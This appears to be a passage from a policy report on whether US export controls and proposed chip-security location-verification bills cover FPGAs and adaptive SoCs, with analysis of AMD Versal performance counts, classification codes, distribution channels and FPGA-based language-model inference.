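AMD's Versal Premium series has a very large fabric, thousands of DSP blocks and fast network interfaces. The 2022 edition of the *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* lists a maximum of 206 eight-bit TOPS for the series, a TPP of 1,648, with no contribution from AI engines. At the rates AMD claims for the VC1902, the largest Premium device of that time would get about 99 TOPS from its 14,352 DSP blocks and about 108 from its 7.35 million logic cells, for a total of 207, almost exactly the published figure. (A logic cell is a marketing unit, and AMD counts each lookup table as about 2.2 of them.)

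More than half of this chip's score therefore comes from multipliers that exist only if a buyer builds them. An exporter who counts only the fixed DSP blocks gets about 790, less than half the threshold. Counting the fabric at eight bits raises the score above 1,600, but the chip would still fall outside both tiers if its total die area exceeded 515 mm². A device this large, made of several dies in one package, probably exceeds that. Counting the fabric at four bits raises the score to about 2,470, and the chip would then need a die area above about 1,540 mm² to stay outside both tiers. Whether the chip is covered could therefore depend on the precision used to count its lookup tables.

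This uncertainty grows with the size of the fabric. The largest Premium device now has 18.5 million logic cells, and AMD sells it mainly for emulating other chips. The fabric alone would score about 2,180 at eight bits and 4,210 at four if it performed at the VC1902's rates. At two bits it would probably pass 4,800, above which die area and marketing no longer matter. The rule uses a theoretical maximum, even though no real design would reach such a figure.

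Much therefore depends on what AMD publishes. The 2022 edition of AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* included aggregate TOPS in its series comparison, but the 2026 edition does not. It lists only logic cells, DSP blocks and AI engines, so an exporter using it has to calculate the total. AMD may have dropped the figures for many reasons.

The 2026 edition also lists Premium devices with up to 472 AI engines. At the VC1902's rate per engine, 472 engines would score about 1,260, and about 6,200 DSP blocks would add enough to reach the threshold of 1,600. Devices in the series have up to 14,352 DSP blocks, so a Premium chip with AI engines could reach the threshold on fixed circuits alone.

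### What AMD has told investors

AMD has concluded that 3A090 covers some of its programmable chips. In its *Form 10-K* for 2024, AMD says the October 2023 rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prevent it from shipping "certain AMD Versal FPGAs" to China without a licence. For certain other Versal devices, it must notify BIS 25 days before shipping, and BIS can then prohibit the shipment or require a licence application. Both requirements also apply to customers elsewhere outside the United States if their ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. The 2023 rule set a general presumption of denial for licences to China, so the licence requirement may amount to a ban for many buyers.

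AMD did not name the devices. In these filings it calls Versal chips FPGAs, although its product literature calls them adaptive SoCs, so the wording does not show whether any chip without AI engines is among them. The licence requirement corresponds to 3A090.a and the notice most likely to 3A090.b. (Chips of 4,800 or more that are not meant for data centres can also go out under a notice, but none of AMD's published Versal figures is that high.)

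AMD's disclosure is hard to reconcile with the eight-bit rates of its AI engines. At those rates, the VC2802 and its twin, the VE2802, are the only AI Core or AI Edge chips to reach 1,600, and they would fall in the strict tier only if their die were no larger than 273 mm². Either the die is that small or AMD counts something more, most likely the 8 × 4 mode. Counting that mode would raise their die-size limit for the strict tier to 547 mm² and bring the VC2602, which has half as many AI engines, to 1,616. Together with the Premium devices that have AI engines, AMD would then have several chips to divide between the two tiers, as its disclosure implies. This is an inference from published rates, and AMD may have used unpublished ones.

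The disclosure is limited evidence of what the law covers, because AMD classified its own products and a cautious company may apply for licences it does not need. But AMD loses sales when it classifies a chip as controlled, and it knows the die areas and true clock speeds, so its conclusion deserves more weight than any calculation from brochures. It shows that the performance definition covers some chips with programmable fabric.

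AMD's later *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter that ended on 28 March, repeats that certain Versal devices need a licence for China. It omits the earlier sentence about notices for other Versal devices, though it still mentions such notices in general terms. AMD may simply have cut a detail when it rewrote the passage to focus mostly on its GPUs. The passage also puts the cost of a 2025 restriction on one GPU, the MI308, at about $440 million, but gives no figure for Versal.

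AMD also warned in 2026 that BIS might not update its performance thresholds in time for new products. That could matter quickly for AMD's embedded line, where output per AI engine nearly doubled in one generation. The first-generation VE2802 delivers 202 eight-bit TOPS from 304 engines, while the second-generation 2VE3858 delivers 184 from 144. A chip with 304 of the newer engines would score about 3,100 at eight bits, even without counting mixed precision or lookup tables.

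### The data-centre exclusion

Note 2 to 3A090 excludes chips that score below 4,800, unless the maker designs or markets them for data centres. Every programmable device in the table except the SN40L scores below 4,800, so the exclusion could in principle cover all the others. It best suits a chip with one purpose, such as a games console processor, whereas an FPGA maker sells the same silicon for many purposes and leaves the buyer to choose.

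The VC2802 and VE2802 illustrate the problem. According to AMD, both have 304 AI engines, 1,312 DSP blocks and 520,704 lookup tables, with the same amount of on-chip memory and the same number of transceivers. They differ in how they connect to a host computer. The VE2802 has one 16-lane PCI Express 4.0 link, and the VC2802 has two eight-lane PCI Express 5.0 links with about twice the combined bandwidth. They may well be the same die under two names. AMD's *Versal AI Edge Series* presents the VE2802's line as a platform for automated driving and for systems with little power or cooling, whereas AMD describes the VC2802's line as its high-compute series. If BIS accepts that distinction, the VC2802 needs a licence or a notice for export to China and the VE2802 may need neither.

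Even the marketing for AMD's embedded line could be read as including data centres. In a product brief, AMD offers AI Edge chips for uses "from edge sensor to CPU accelerator", and data-centre operators also buy accelerators for their CPUs. This one phrase is weak evidence that AMD intends to sell to them, but Note 2 does not define "marketed" or set a minimum amount of marketing.

The VC1902 is harder to classify because AMD sells it for both purposes under one model number. AMD offers an industrial version that works at −40 °C and also puts the chip on the VCK5000, a server card. AMD promoted the chip with results from the data-centre division of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, and Xilinx's *Versal AI Core Series VCK190 Evaluation Kit* advertises a board with the same chip for "cloud, network, and edge applications". On a plain reading of Note 2, that marketing disqualifies every VC1902,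 including one that a Chinese hospital supplier wants for a scanner. Whether this matters depends on what the exporter counts, which can give the chip a score of 1,064, 1,405 or 1,621.

There is less doubt about AMD's Alveo cards, because the company describes them as accelerators for data-centre work. When AMD announced the Alveo V70 in early 2023, it advertised about 400 TOPS at 75 watts. That figure matches the VC2802's 8 × 4-bit rate, but it could also be a sparse eight-bit rate, which would lead to a different score.

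The test could be read even more literally. AMD's annual report for 2024 lists nearly all of the company's programmable lines under "Data Center Products", from the large Virtex FPGAs to the inexpensive Spartan ones, and does not separate AI Edge from the rest of Versal. If a list for investors counts as marketing, the exclusion covers no chip in those families. Spartan devices would still be uncontrolled because their scores are far too low, but the VE2802 and perhaps the 2VE3858 would be controlled. BIS would more plausibly look at the brochure for the individual chip. AMD also reports sales of FPGAs and adaptive SoCs in its embedded segment, so the annual report supports either view.

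If MX6 counts, the exclusion may be the only thing that keeps the 2VE3858 out of 3A090. BIS would have to accept that a chip for cars and cameras is not a data-centre chip. The 2VE3858 has 36 billion transistors (AMD, 2024), so a foundry would also need AMD's own figures to clear it, as with the VU19P.

One argument for the exclusion is scale. A buyer who wanted to match the eight-bit arithmetic of one 72-GPU Rubin rack with VE2802s would need about 6,200 of them, plus boards, power and networking, and would then have to program the system. Without the exclusion, BIS would have to process licences for driver-assistance systems and factory cameras to guard against that small risk. The objection is that the exclusion depends more on how the maker describes a chip than on the chip's circuits. A Chinese server company could mount VE2802s on plug-in cards as easily as a carmaker could mount them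 in a vehicle, and BIS could not tell from the chip itself which had happened.

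## Which classification codes, vendors and sales channels a mandate would cover

BIS controlled exports of FPGAs long before it defined AI chips, and most large FPGAs still fall under the older entries on its control list. The bills in Congress define covered chips mainly by export classification code, so a chip with enough computing power to count as an AI chip could fall outside a mandate if the bill omits its code.

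### The entries written for programmable logic

Large FPGAs belong under entry 3A001.a.7. According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, in August 2026 this entry covered programmable logic devices with either more than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs (signal connections that each use one wire) or a combined one-way transceiver rate of at least 500 gigabits per second. The combined rate is the number of transceivers multiplied by the top speed of each.

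The VU13P's 128 transceivers carry 4,192 gigabits per second in each direction, more than eight times the limit. Sixteen of them would be enough to exceed it, at 524 gigabits per second. In a slower grade that ran at 28 gigabits per second each, the same sixteen would total 448, which is below the limit.

Both tests measure how much data a chip can take in and pass on, which matters in radar, signals interception and network equipment. Neither counts multiplications, so an exporter may need a licence for the VU13P even though its TPP is too low for 3A090 on every count. The list also controls FPGAs on other grounds, such as a rating for temperatures above 125 °C or below −55 °C, or fast analogue-to-digital converters on the same chip.

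The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) sets out the licence rules for 3A001. FPGAs under a.7 need a licence, on national security grounds, for export to China and many other countries, but not to close American allies. An exception waives the licence for Country Group B, a long list of mostly friendly states that excludes China and Russia. Until 2020, another exception let exporters ship these FPGAs to civilian customers in China, so Chinese companies could legally build up large stocks.

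Smaller devices come under 3A991, a residual entry for electronics that 3A001 does not control. Paragraph d covers programmable logic with 200 to 700 inputs and outputs. These devices are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, which in practice means exporters need a licence for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Exporters can sell to civilian buyers in China without a licence, but they need one for known military buyers. Since 2022 BIS has also required a licence to export anything on the control list to Russia or Belarus.

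Paragraph p, which BIS added in October 2022 together with 3A090, covers chips of any type that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). At eight bits, that is a TPP of 64, one twenty-fifth of the lowest 3A090 threshold. The Alveo U250, a modest card, performs four times that many operations. The paragraph also covers chips that transfer at least 150 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, but this alternative test adds little for FPGAs. An FPGA whose transceivers reach that combined rate carries 600 gigabits per second in each direction, which already puts it in 3A001.a.7.

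| Code | What puts an FPGA there | Licence for a civilian buyer in China |
|---|---|---|
| EAR99 (not on the list) | fails every test below | no |
| 3A991.d | 200 to 700 inputs and outputs | no |
| 3A991.p | 8 trillion operations per second | no |
| 3A001.a.7 | over 700 inputs and outputs, or 500 Gb/s one way | yes |
| 5A002 | encryption of data | usually no, under an exception |
| 3A090, 3A001.z or 5A002.z | the AI chip parameters | yes, or a notice in the lighter tier |

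### The .z paragraphs and encryption

Some chips that meet the AI chip parameters also fit an older entry on the control list. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered them with a phrase that extended the new controls to items elsewhere on the list that met or exceeded the parameters of 3A090. Exporters complained that the phrase was burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply, because they had to check products under every other code. In 2023 BIS replaced it with an explicit list, adding a paragraph lettered z to nine codes: 3A001 for electronics, 4A003, 4A004 and 4A005 for computers, and 5A002, 5A004, 5A992, 5D002 and 5D992 for encryption products and software.

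Each .z paragraph covers items already described under its own code that also reach a stated performance level. For 3A001.z and 5A002.z, the AI chip entries set that level. The 2023 rule required licences for China, Russia and several dozen other countries. BIS presumes denial for China, Macau and every other country under an American arms embargo, and approval for the rest.

Adaptive SoCs with the same computing performance can have different classification codes, depending on their transceivers and encryption functions. Suppose one has a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of 4, and its maker sells it for data centres. With few transceivers and no encryption function, it belongs under 3A090. With 40 transceivers at 32 gigabits per second, it also meets the criteria in 3A001.a.7, and its code becomes 3A001.z. If it can encrypt data as well, the maker may have to classify it as 5A002.z.

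Encryption controls matter for FPGAs because makers increasingly build cryptographic circuits into them. In the Altera forum thread *FPGA A5ED013AB23AE2V Security Category*, a customer posting as Lancelot asked about an Agilex 5 part classified under 5A002. An Altera employee confirmed the code and gave the reference number of the BIS review behind it. 5A002 is formally stricter than 3A001.a.7 because its national security control covers every country except Canada, but most encryption products are exported under a license exception with three branches. The customer asked which branch applied, and the employee replied that Altera's ordering database does not hold that information.

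The part is small and far below the AI chip thresholds, so it does not belong in 5A002.z. But the exchange shows that the listing gives only "5A002", which would not be enough for a distributor who had to know whether a larger Agilex or Versal device belonged under 5A002.z. BIS tried to reduce this problem in 2023 by changing its export clearance rules to make .z shipments easier to identify.

A mandate would probably not bring many more chips under classification code 5A002. The code covers cryptography that keeps data confidential, but not authentication or digital signatures. A chip that signs a reply to a location server uses only these excluded functions. The code could apply if the maker also encrypted the traffic between the chip and the server.

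### Whether the bills reach 5A002.z

The Senate's Chip Security Act, as introduced, named 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips and 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers and other products. The House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft, lists the same four codes and adds any code that is "a successor or substantially similar" to them. This definition plainly covers an FPGA classified under 3A001.z, but covers one under 5A002.z only if 5A002.z counts as a similar code.

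BIS created 5A002.z and 3A001.z in the same rule, for the same purpose, with the same performance test, which is a good reason to call them similar. But nine codes had .z paragraphs when Congress wrote the definition, and the drafters named only two, so a court could infer that they meant to leave out the other seven. A maker with a borderline chip would also have a reason to emphasize its encryption function, since that might take the chip out of the mandate without changing its arithmetic capability.

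The June 2026 text from Huizenga settles the point by naming 5A002.z, along with 3A090, 4A090 and "related .z" codes. The last phrase must include 3A001.z, which the text no longer names. Read literally, the phrase may be too broad. Some .z paragraphs refer to the milder limits in 3A991.p, so a data-centre chip with 8 trillion operations per second might be covered. Congress is very unlikely to have intended that, and the Secretary of Commerce would probably read the phrase more narrowly.

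The June text adds "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". Similarity now depends on the product, whereas the 2025 draft compared codes. This closes any remaining gap between codes, because a chip that meets the AI parameters is similar to one under 3A090 even if it is classified under an unexpected code.

The phrase "functionally equivalent" adds much less coverage for chips below the performance parameters. An FPGA can carry out the same functions as an AI chip, only more slowly, so without some minimum speed every FPGA would be "functionally equivalent" to a GPU. The text sets no minimum. It requires the Secretary to revise the definition routinely, but only to confine it to data-centre products. BIS's 2022 catch-all did refer to a number, yet BIS still abandoned it as too hard to apply. The safest reading is that the new phrase covers misclassified AI chips and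 leaves the performance thresholds unchanged.

Two clauses in the June text are also inconsistent about data centres. The exclusion in the definition depends on "use in a data center", but a later clause does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms for products not meant for "artificial intelligence datacenter use". An FPGA on a network or storage card could be meant for data centres but not for AI. It would then meet the definition, but the Secretary would have no duty to require mechanisms for it.

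Mast (2026), the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed another model in an amendment to the same defence bill. The amendment would require licences for AI chips bound for China and a few other countries. Like S. 4456, a Senate bill (GovInfo copy), it names classification codes, but it also covers any chip that meets the TPP and density thresholds, whatever its code. A chip with an encryption function would therefore still be covered if it met those thresholds. However, the amendment fixes the method of calculating TPP as it stood on 1 January 2026, so the uncertainty about lookup tables would become part of the law.

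Mast's amendment also covers chips by bandwidth alone: 1,400 gigabytes per second to DRAM, 1,100 to other chips, or 1,700 for the two together. For FPGAs this may matter more than TPP. The VU13P's transceivers fall just under the 1,100 limit with both directions combined. AMD advertises its Versal HBM devices, which have stacked memory in the package, as having 820 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 5.6 terabits (700 gigabytes) per second of serial bandwidth. If the serial figure is for one direction only, the chip is covered when both directions are counted, at 1,400, but not when only one is, because its total with memory is then 1,520. The amendment doesn't specify which count to use. AMD sells such a device on the Alveo V80, a data-centre card, so the exclusion would not exempt it.

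### Options for bringing more FPGAs in

If Congress or BIS wanted a mandate to cover more programmable chips, the simplest change would be to lower the TPP threshold. Covering the Alveo U250, which has a published TPP of 266, would mean lowering the threshold from 1,600 to about 250, or 31 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Microsoft requires 40 trillion from the AI processors in its Copilot+ laptops, so the rule would depend heavily on the data-centre exclusion to avoid regulating personal computers.

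With that exclusion, the rule would mainly affect, among FPGA users, telecom operators that run accelerator cards in their data centres and hospitals or research institutes that process scans on servers. Without it, the rule would also cover driver-assistance computers, factory inspection cameras, ultrasound machines and radar. The counting method would also matter more at a lower threshold. At a threshold of 500, the rule would cover the VU13P under some counting methods but not others.

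A separate criterion for FPGAs would avoid that dispute if it used quantities fixed at manufacture. BIS already has one in 3A001.a.7, and Congress could add that code to the definition in a few words. Other governments use the same tests, which come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some 40 countries to coordinate export controls. In *EP3C16U256C8N*, JosephBenedict quoted the tests from Singapore's 2021 strategic goods order when he asked Intel to classify a chip for a sale to RTX, the American defence contractor. The chip was a small, old Cyclone III with no high-speed transceivers. The exporter still felt obliged to check it, which suggests that a rule can create paperwork for devices well beyond those it targets.

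The drawback of 3A001.a.7 is that it selects FPGAs by their communications capacity. The burden would fall mostly on telecom equipment makers, because base stations, routers and optical links need many fast transceivers. It would also affect makers of CT scanners that collect signals from thousands of detectors at once, and allied defence companies that build radar and electronic warfare systems. Most industrial controllers use smaller FPGAs and would not be covered. Restricting the criterion to data-centre products would exempt nearly all of these users, but it would still cover network cards that do no AI work.

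Such criteria also become outdated as chips improve. A 2001 edition of the control list, available on cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's site cr.yp.to, covered FPGAs with more than 30,000 usable gates, a gate delay under 0.4 nanoseconds or a toggle frequency above 133 MHz. The number of lookup tables in the VU13P is more than 50 times that gate limit. BIS later dropped all three measures. Transceiver speeds have also risen, so a limit of 500 gigabits per second will cover more and more ordinary chips.

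A better criterion for AI would be the hardware count already suggested for exporters, which counts only the fixed multipliers. A limit of 500 would cover the VU13P but not the VU19P. That suits a rule about running AI models, though buyers use the VU19P to test new chip designs, which a regulator may care about for other reasons.

The remaining option is to name product families, such as Versal AI Core or Stratix 10 NX. BIS did something similar in August 2022, when it sent letters telling Nvidia and AMD that particular GPUs needed licences for China. A named list would let exporters know which products were covered without doing any calculations. But product families are commercial groupings. Versal ranges from small chips for cameras to very large ones for network equipment, so naming all of it would affect makers of industrial vision systems, 5G radios, ultrasound machines and radar.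 Naming only AI Core would miss the VE2802, the AI Edge equivalent of AI Core's VC2802. A list would also not cover new suppliers until someone updated it.

The 2020 text of BIS's entry 3A001 listed "Neural network integrated circuits" without giving any number. By August 2026, BIS had removed that line and marked its paragraph as reserved. If the line had stayed, it might have covered nearly every modern phone processor. Of the options here, the count of fixed multipliers is most likely to select the right FPGAs, because a maker cannot change it by renaming the chip.

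### Distributors and chips already abroad

FPGAs go to many thousands of customers, often a few at a time, and much of the trade is through distributors, whereas data-centre GPUs go in large lots to a limited number of server makers and cloud companies. Before AMD bought it, Xilinx made a large part of its sales, around half in some years, through one distributor, Avnet. Anyone can order single FPGAs from online catalogues. The chip is then built into equipment such as a scanner or a radio mast, and the chipmaker may never learn who owns it.

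This weakens two of the mechanisms that Huizenga would accept, company statements and on-site audits. A company that gives a statement must keep continuous control over the operation, repair and disposal of the chips. A cloud provider with FPGAs in its own racks can promise that, but a distributor can't, nor can an equipment maker whose customers own the equipment. Audits are possible anywhere, but they cost too much for a customer with three chips. The data-centre limit helps because most covered programmable chips would sit on server cards, which have fewer and larger buyers.

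The text lets the Secretary keep a record of each covered product's location and user, and demand the information for it from anyone involved in design, sale or distribution, including intermediaries. For FPGAs, the duty to provide mechanisms would fall on companies such as AMD and Altera and their exporters, because it does not apply to foundries unless they also design the chip.

The requirement mostly does not cover chips already in use, because it applies when someone exports a covered product, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It never applies inside the United States. A Malaysian company that bought a card in 2024 can keep using it where it is without the required mechanism. If the company sells the card to another firm in Malaysia in 2029, the sale is likely to count as an in-country transfer and the requirement could apply, though few second-hand dealers will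 know about it.

Long product lives make this stock unusually important for FPGAs. Xilinx launched its 7 series in 2010, and AMD has promised to keep supplying it until at least 2035 because makers of medical and industrial equipment cannot easily redesign a certified product. Factories will therefore still be making old designs years after a mandate takes effect, with security circuits chosen a decade or more earlier.

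### FPGAs in Russian weapons

Solid evidence shows that FPGAs reach users barred from buying them. *Silicon Lifeline*, published in 2022 by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems that Ukrainian forces had captured or recovered. It identified at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them American, and listed Xilinx and Altera among the makers. Ukrainian investigators have since reported finding FPGAs from both brands in cruise missiles and drones.

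Altera lists its Agilex 5 part under a tariff code that begins with 8542.39. This is one of four chip codes in the top tier of the list of goods that the United States and its allies most want to keep from Russia's arms industry. The code also covers many other kinds of chip, so trade statistics cannot show how many FPGAs reach Russia.

This evidence supports an AI chip mandate less strongly than it appears to. Only about 80 of the 450 kinds of component in *Silicon Lifeline* were under American export controls, so many could have left the United States legally before 2022. A missile guidance computer needs a small, rugged FPGA, usually of an older generation, which none of the bills' definitions would cover. Even if they did cover it, location verification would fail because a chip in a missile never contacts a server.

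The Russian cases show that chips are diverted from the ordinary sales channel. In 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised AMD, Intel (then Altera's owner) and two other chipmakers for weak checks on their distributors. The same intermediaries could supply a smuggler with a few hundred Versal chips for AI work, but these would match only a handful of current GPUs, so the smuggler would do better to divert the GPUs.

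### Chinese suppliers and the conditions on AMD

An American mandate would not directly bind Chinese FPGA makers. Pango Microsystems, in Shenzhen, sells mainly to communications companies. Anlogic, in Shanghai, sells mainly to industrial and display manufacturers, and Fudan Microelectronics, also in Shanghai, sells mainly to aerospace companies and other customers that need high reliability. A 28-nanometre Fudan device has about 700,000 logic cells and 80 transceivers that each run at up to 13.1 gigabits per second. Their combined data rate of 1,048 gigabits per second is more than twice the limit in 3A001.a.7, so China can already make a chip that the United States would control for its transceiver data rate.

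None of the three companies appears to sell anything near a TPP of 1,600. Fudan's device has less than a fifth of the logic cells of the VU13P, which is itself far from counting as an AI chip. In September 2025, BIS added Fudan to its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology, and that will make it harder for the company to move to more advanced manufacturing.

A broad mandate would therefore do the most commercial harm in the middle of the market. A Chinese or Southeast Asian maker of industrial equipment could avoid the tracking by replacing a mid-range AMD chip with one from Pango or Anlogic. Buyers of high-end FPGAs have no Chinese alternative, though for AI work they could choose a Chinese AI processor. Under Huizenga, the Secretary must assess foreign products every year and may waive the mandate if it unduly burdens American companies and harms national security,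 provided that other export powers have failed to deal with a large enough supply of uncovered foreign chips. He must send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days before issuing a waiver. The case for a waiver might be easy to make for FPGAs of moderate size, but it would be hard to make for the few that reach the AI parameters.

AMD also has obligations to China, whose State Administration for Market Regulation approved its purchase of Xilinx in January 2022 on several conditions. AMD must continue to supply Xilinx FPGAs to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, must not force customers to buy them together with its processors, and must keep them compatible with other companies' chips. It must also preserve the FPGAs' "flexibility and programmability". AMD can apply for release from these conditions after six years, in January 2028. If the Chip Security Act becomes law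 around the end of 2026, its one-year deadline will fall at almost the same time.

A location check that leaves the chip's functions alone would probably not breach these terms. A mechanism that limited which configuration files a Chinese customer could load would directly conflict with the condition on programmability. AMD would still have to follow American law, under which it already withholds certain Versal devices from China, but the Chinese regulator could penalise it for doing so. In September 2025 the same regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law and the conditions on its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment. Two months earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in a GPU for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied building in such features. AMD can therefore expect China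 to object even to a mild mechanism, and the merger conditions already give the Chinese authorities legal grounds to act.

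## How FPGAs are used for AI inference and what the formula leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip can multiply, so it is a good guide to how quickly the chip can train a model or process a long prompt. It is less useful for predicting the speed of inference (running a trained model) when the chip generates text for one user, because the chip then spends most of its time fetching the model from memory. An FPGA that scores far below the 3A090 thresholds can therefore run a language model at a useful speed.

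### A pipeline for one model or a processor for many

An engineer can run a neural network on an FPGA by building a custom pipeline, in which each layer has its own circuits and passes its results directly to the next. Alternatively, she can build a general processor from the FPGA's programmable logic, which executes a list of instructions and takes the model as data.

A pipeline produces results with little delay because intermediate results stay on the chip and no circuit has to fetch instructions. This also saves energy, since moving data to and from external memory uses far more energy than multiplying it. Each layer can use exactly as many bits as it needs, whereas a GPU supports only a few number formats. FINN, one of the tools surveyed in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), generates such pipelines automatically. However, a different network usually needs a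 different configuration file, which design tools may take hours to produce for a large chip. A large language model also has too many layers to fit on one chip at once.

If a processor is built in the FPGA's fabric, the owner can change models by loading new weights and instructions without changing the configuration file. A regulator who approved that file would therefore have approved every model the processor can run. This approach wastes some circuitry and requires many instructions. In *FlightLLM*, Dai, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built such a processor for compressed language models. They found that instructions for prompts of up to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments these models process) would fill about a terabyte. Sharing instructions among prompts of similar length and reusing the same instruction file for different parts of the chip cut this to 4.77 gigabytes. Merging similar memory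 instructions reduced it to 3.25 gigabytes.

Some newer designs mix the two approaches. *FlexLLM* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) runs Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, using a pipeline to read the prompt and a single set of circuits, reused for each layer, to write the answer. Each part has its own configuration file, and the FPGA card switches between them in about 0.3 seconds.

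Every FPGA design gives up some clock speed for flexibility, because signals have to cross programmable switches. Zhang and colleagues reached about 300 MHz. In *Cruella*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran their accelerator at 185 MHz, against 1,740 MHz for the Nvidia GPU they compared it with.

Building an FPGA accelerator also takes a lot of engineering time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this kind of accelerator usually takes one to two years to develop, and the hardware description can exceed 100,000 lines when engineers write it by hand. They finished theirs in under two months with about 1,000 lines by using a library of ready-made circuits. A GPU programmer can often run a new model on the day it is released.

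In return, the FPGA owner can adopt number formats that did not exist when the chip was made. MXFP4, a format that manufacturers standardised in 2023, stores weights as four-bit numbers in blocks of 32 with a shared eight-bit scale, which averages 4.25 bits per weight. Yang and colleagues added it to the Alveo U55C, an AMD card from 2021, with a new configuration file. But the extra circuits crowded the FPGA so much that the team had to halve the width of another unit before the routing software could connect everything. Their comparison GPU, an A40 from 2020, can store the same weights but has to convert each one to 16 bits before multiplying.

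### Why memory bandwidth limits text generation

A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt, so arithmetic limits the speed. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. During this stage, called decode, the chip has to fetch all the weights again for every token, and it uses each weight in only one multiply-accumulate.

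Suppose a model has 8 billion eight-bit weights and the chip reads memory at 800 gigabytes per second. The weights take up 8 gigabytes, so reading them once takes a hundredth of a second, and the chip can generate at most 100 tokens per second for one user. Each token needs 8 billion multiply-accumulates, or 16 billion operations, so 100 tokens per second requires 1.6 trillion operations per second. That corresponds to a TPP of 12.8, and the lowest threshold in 3A090 is 125 times higher.

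The size of the model and the width of its weights make no difference to this result. A chip that reads *B* bytes per second receives 8*B* / *b* weights of *b* bits each second and performs one multiply-accumulate on each, so the TPP it can use is

TPP = 2 × (8*B* / *b*) × *b* / 10¹² = 16*B* / 10¹²

A chip that writes for one user therefore needs a TPP of only 16 for every terabyte per second of memory bandwidth. (The figure is higher if the weights meet wider numbers. With four-bit weights and 16-bit inputs, it is 64.)

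Arithmetic speed becomes important again when a chip serves many users at once. With *n* users, it uses each weight it fetches for *n* tokens, and the TPP it can use rises to 16*nB* / 10¹². At 800 gigabytes per second, 125 users would be enough to use the full capacity of a chip with a TPP of 1,600. The chip also has to reread each user's KV cache, its record of the conversation, which grows with the length of the text and can't be shared between users.

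Results from working designs match the calculation. The accelerator from Yang and colleagues performs at most 4,096 multiplications per clock cycle at 185 MHz, with 16-bit inputs, which gives a TPP of about 24. It generates 37 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B, several times faster than most people read. BIS would give the chip a higher score because the design uses only a quarter of the chip's DSP blocks, but the extra multipliers would not speed up generation for one user at a time.

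Much smaller devices can run the same class of model. *Pushing up to the Limit of Memory Bandwidth and Capacity Utilization* (2025) describes running a model with 7 billion weights on the KV260, a small AMD board for cameras and robots. The model filled 93 per cent of the board's memory. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences then ran Llama 3 8B on the same board at 4.8 tokens per second and on a larger one, the ZCU104, at 8.6. According to *Hummingbird* (2025), their design used 93 to 94 per cent of the available memory bandwidth, so more arithmetic capacity would have made it almost no faster.

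The formula can rank chips in the wrong order for this task. AMD's VCK5000 card carries the VC1902, whose AI engines alone score 1,064, but the card's ordinary memory delivers only about 100 gigabytes per second. The Alveo V80's DSP blocks score less than half as much as those engines, but its stacked memory delivers 820 gigabytes per second, so it could generate text for one user up to eight times as fast.

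Some designs also replace multiplication with table lookups, which the formula does not count. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sorts short groups of weights and inputs into a limited number of typical patterns and calculates the product of every pair of patterns in advance. While the model runs, the chip finds the nearest pattern for each group of inputs and looks up the product in a table. The paper reports a fourfold cut in arithmetic operations. The method suits FPGAs because they have many small memories close to their logic. The V80 has nearly 15 times as many on-chip memory blocks as Nvidia's A100 GPU, with 2.5 times the total capacity.

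### What experiments have found

Microsoft ran the best-known FPGA inference service, Project Brainwave, in its Bing search engine and Azure cloud. Microsoft built a processor in the fabric and divided each model among many FPGAs to keep the weights in on-chip memory, which avoids the bandwidth limit. One Stratix 10 FPGA reached 39.5 trillion floating-point operations per second on single requests, according to *Serving DNNs in Real Time at Datacenter Scale with Project Brainwave*. In *A Configurable Cloud-Scale DNN Processor for Real-Time AI*, Microsoft's engineers claimed that Brainwave, also handling one request at a time, ran large recurrent networks (an older design for speech and text) at more than ten times the speed of contemporary GPUs.

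Intel's Stratix 10 NX, with its fixed tensor blocks, extended that lead for a while. The dissertation *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (2026) reviews work on the chip, including an improved Brainwave processor that ran recurrent networks up to 3.5 times as fast as earlier FPGA designs and a speech-generation model that clearly outperformed a version on Nvidia's V100 GPU. *Systolic Sparse Tensor Slices* (2025) notes that Altera's Agilex 5 and Achronix's Speedster7t also have fixed circuits for AI arithmetic in their fabric.

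Language models are harder for FPGAs to run because their weights rarely fit on the chip. FlightLLM was the most cited early attempt at a model of useful size. Dai and colleagues compressed LLaMA2-7B to an average of 3.5 bits per weight and ran it on an Alveo U280 card, one request at a time. It finished about 1.2 times as fast as a V100S GPU with optimised software and produced 3.8 times as many tokens per joule as an A100. In simulation, a newer FPGA, the VHK158, reached an estimated 92.5 tokens per second, but GPU software released while they were finishing the paper reached 196.8 on an A100 with four-bit weights. FlightLLM's advantage also shrank with more simultaneous requests. The U280 was weakest at reading prompts, and *HyCoInfer* (2026) puts its delay before the first token at nearly 30 times the A100's.

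GPU software has kept improving since. He et al. calculate that an A100 with current optimisations is 2 to 6.4 times as fast as the best earlier FPGA designs, with similar or better energy efficiency. Their design and three others from 2026 are attempts to regain the lead for FPGAs, and all four generate text for one request at a time.

| Design | Device | Model and precision | GPU baseline | Result |
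|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Alveo V80 | Qwen 3 1.7B, eight-bit lookup tables | A100 and AMD MI210 | FPGA 1.1 to 3.3 times as fast, 3.1 to 6.6 times the energy efficiency |
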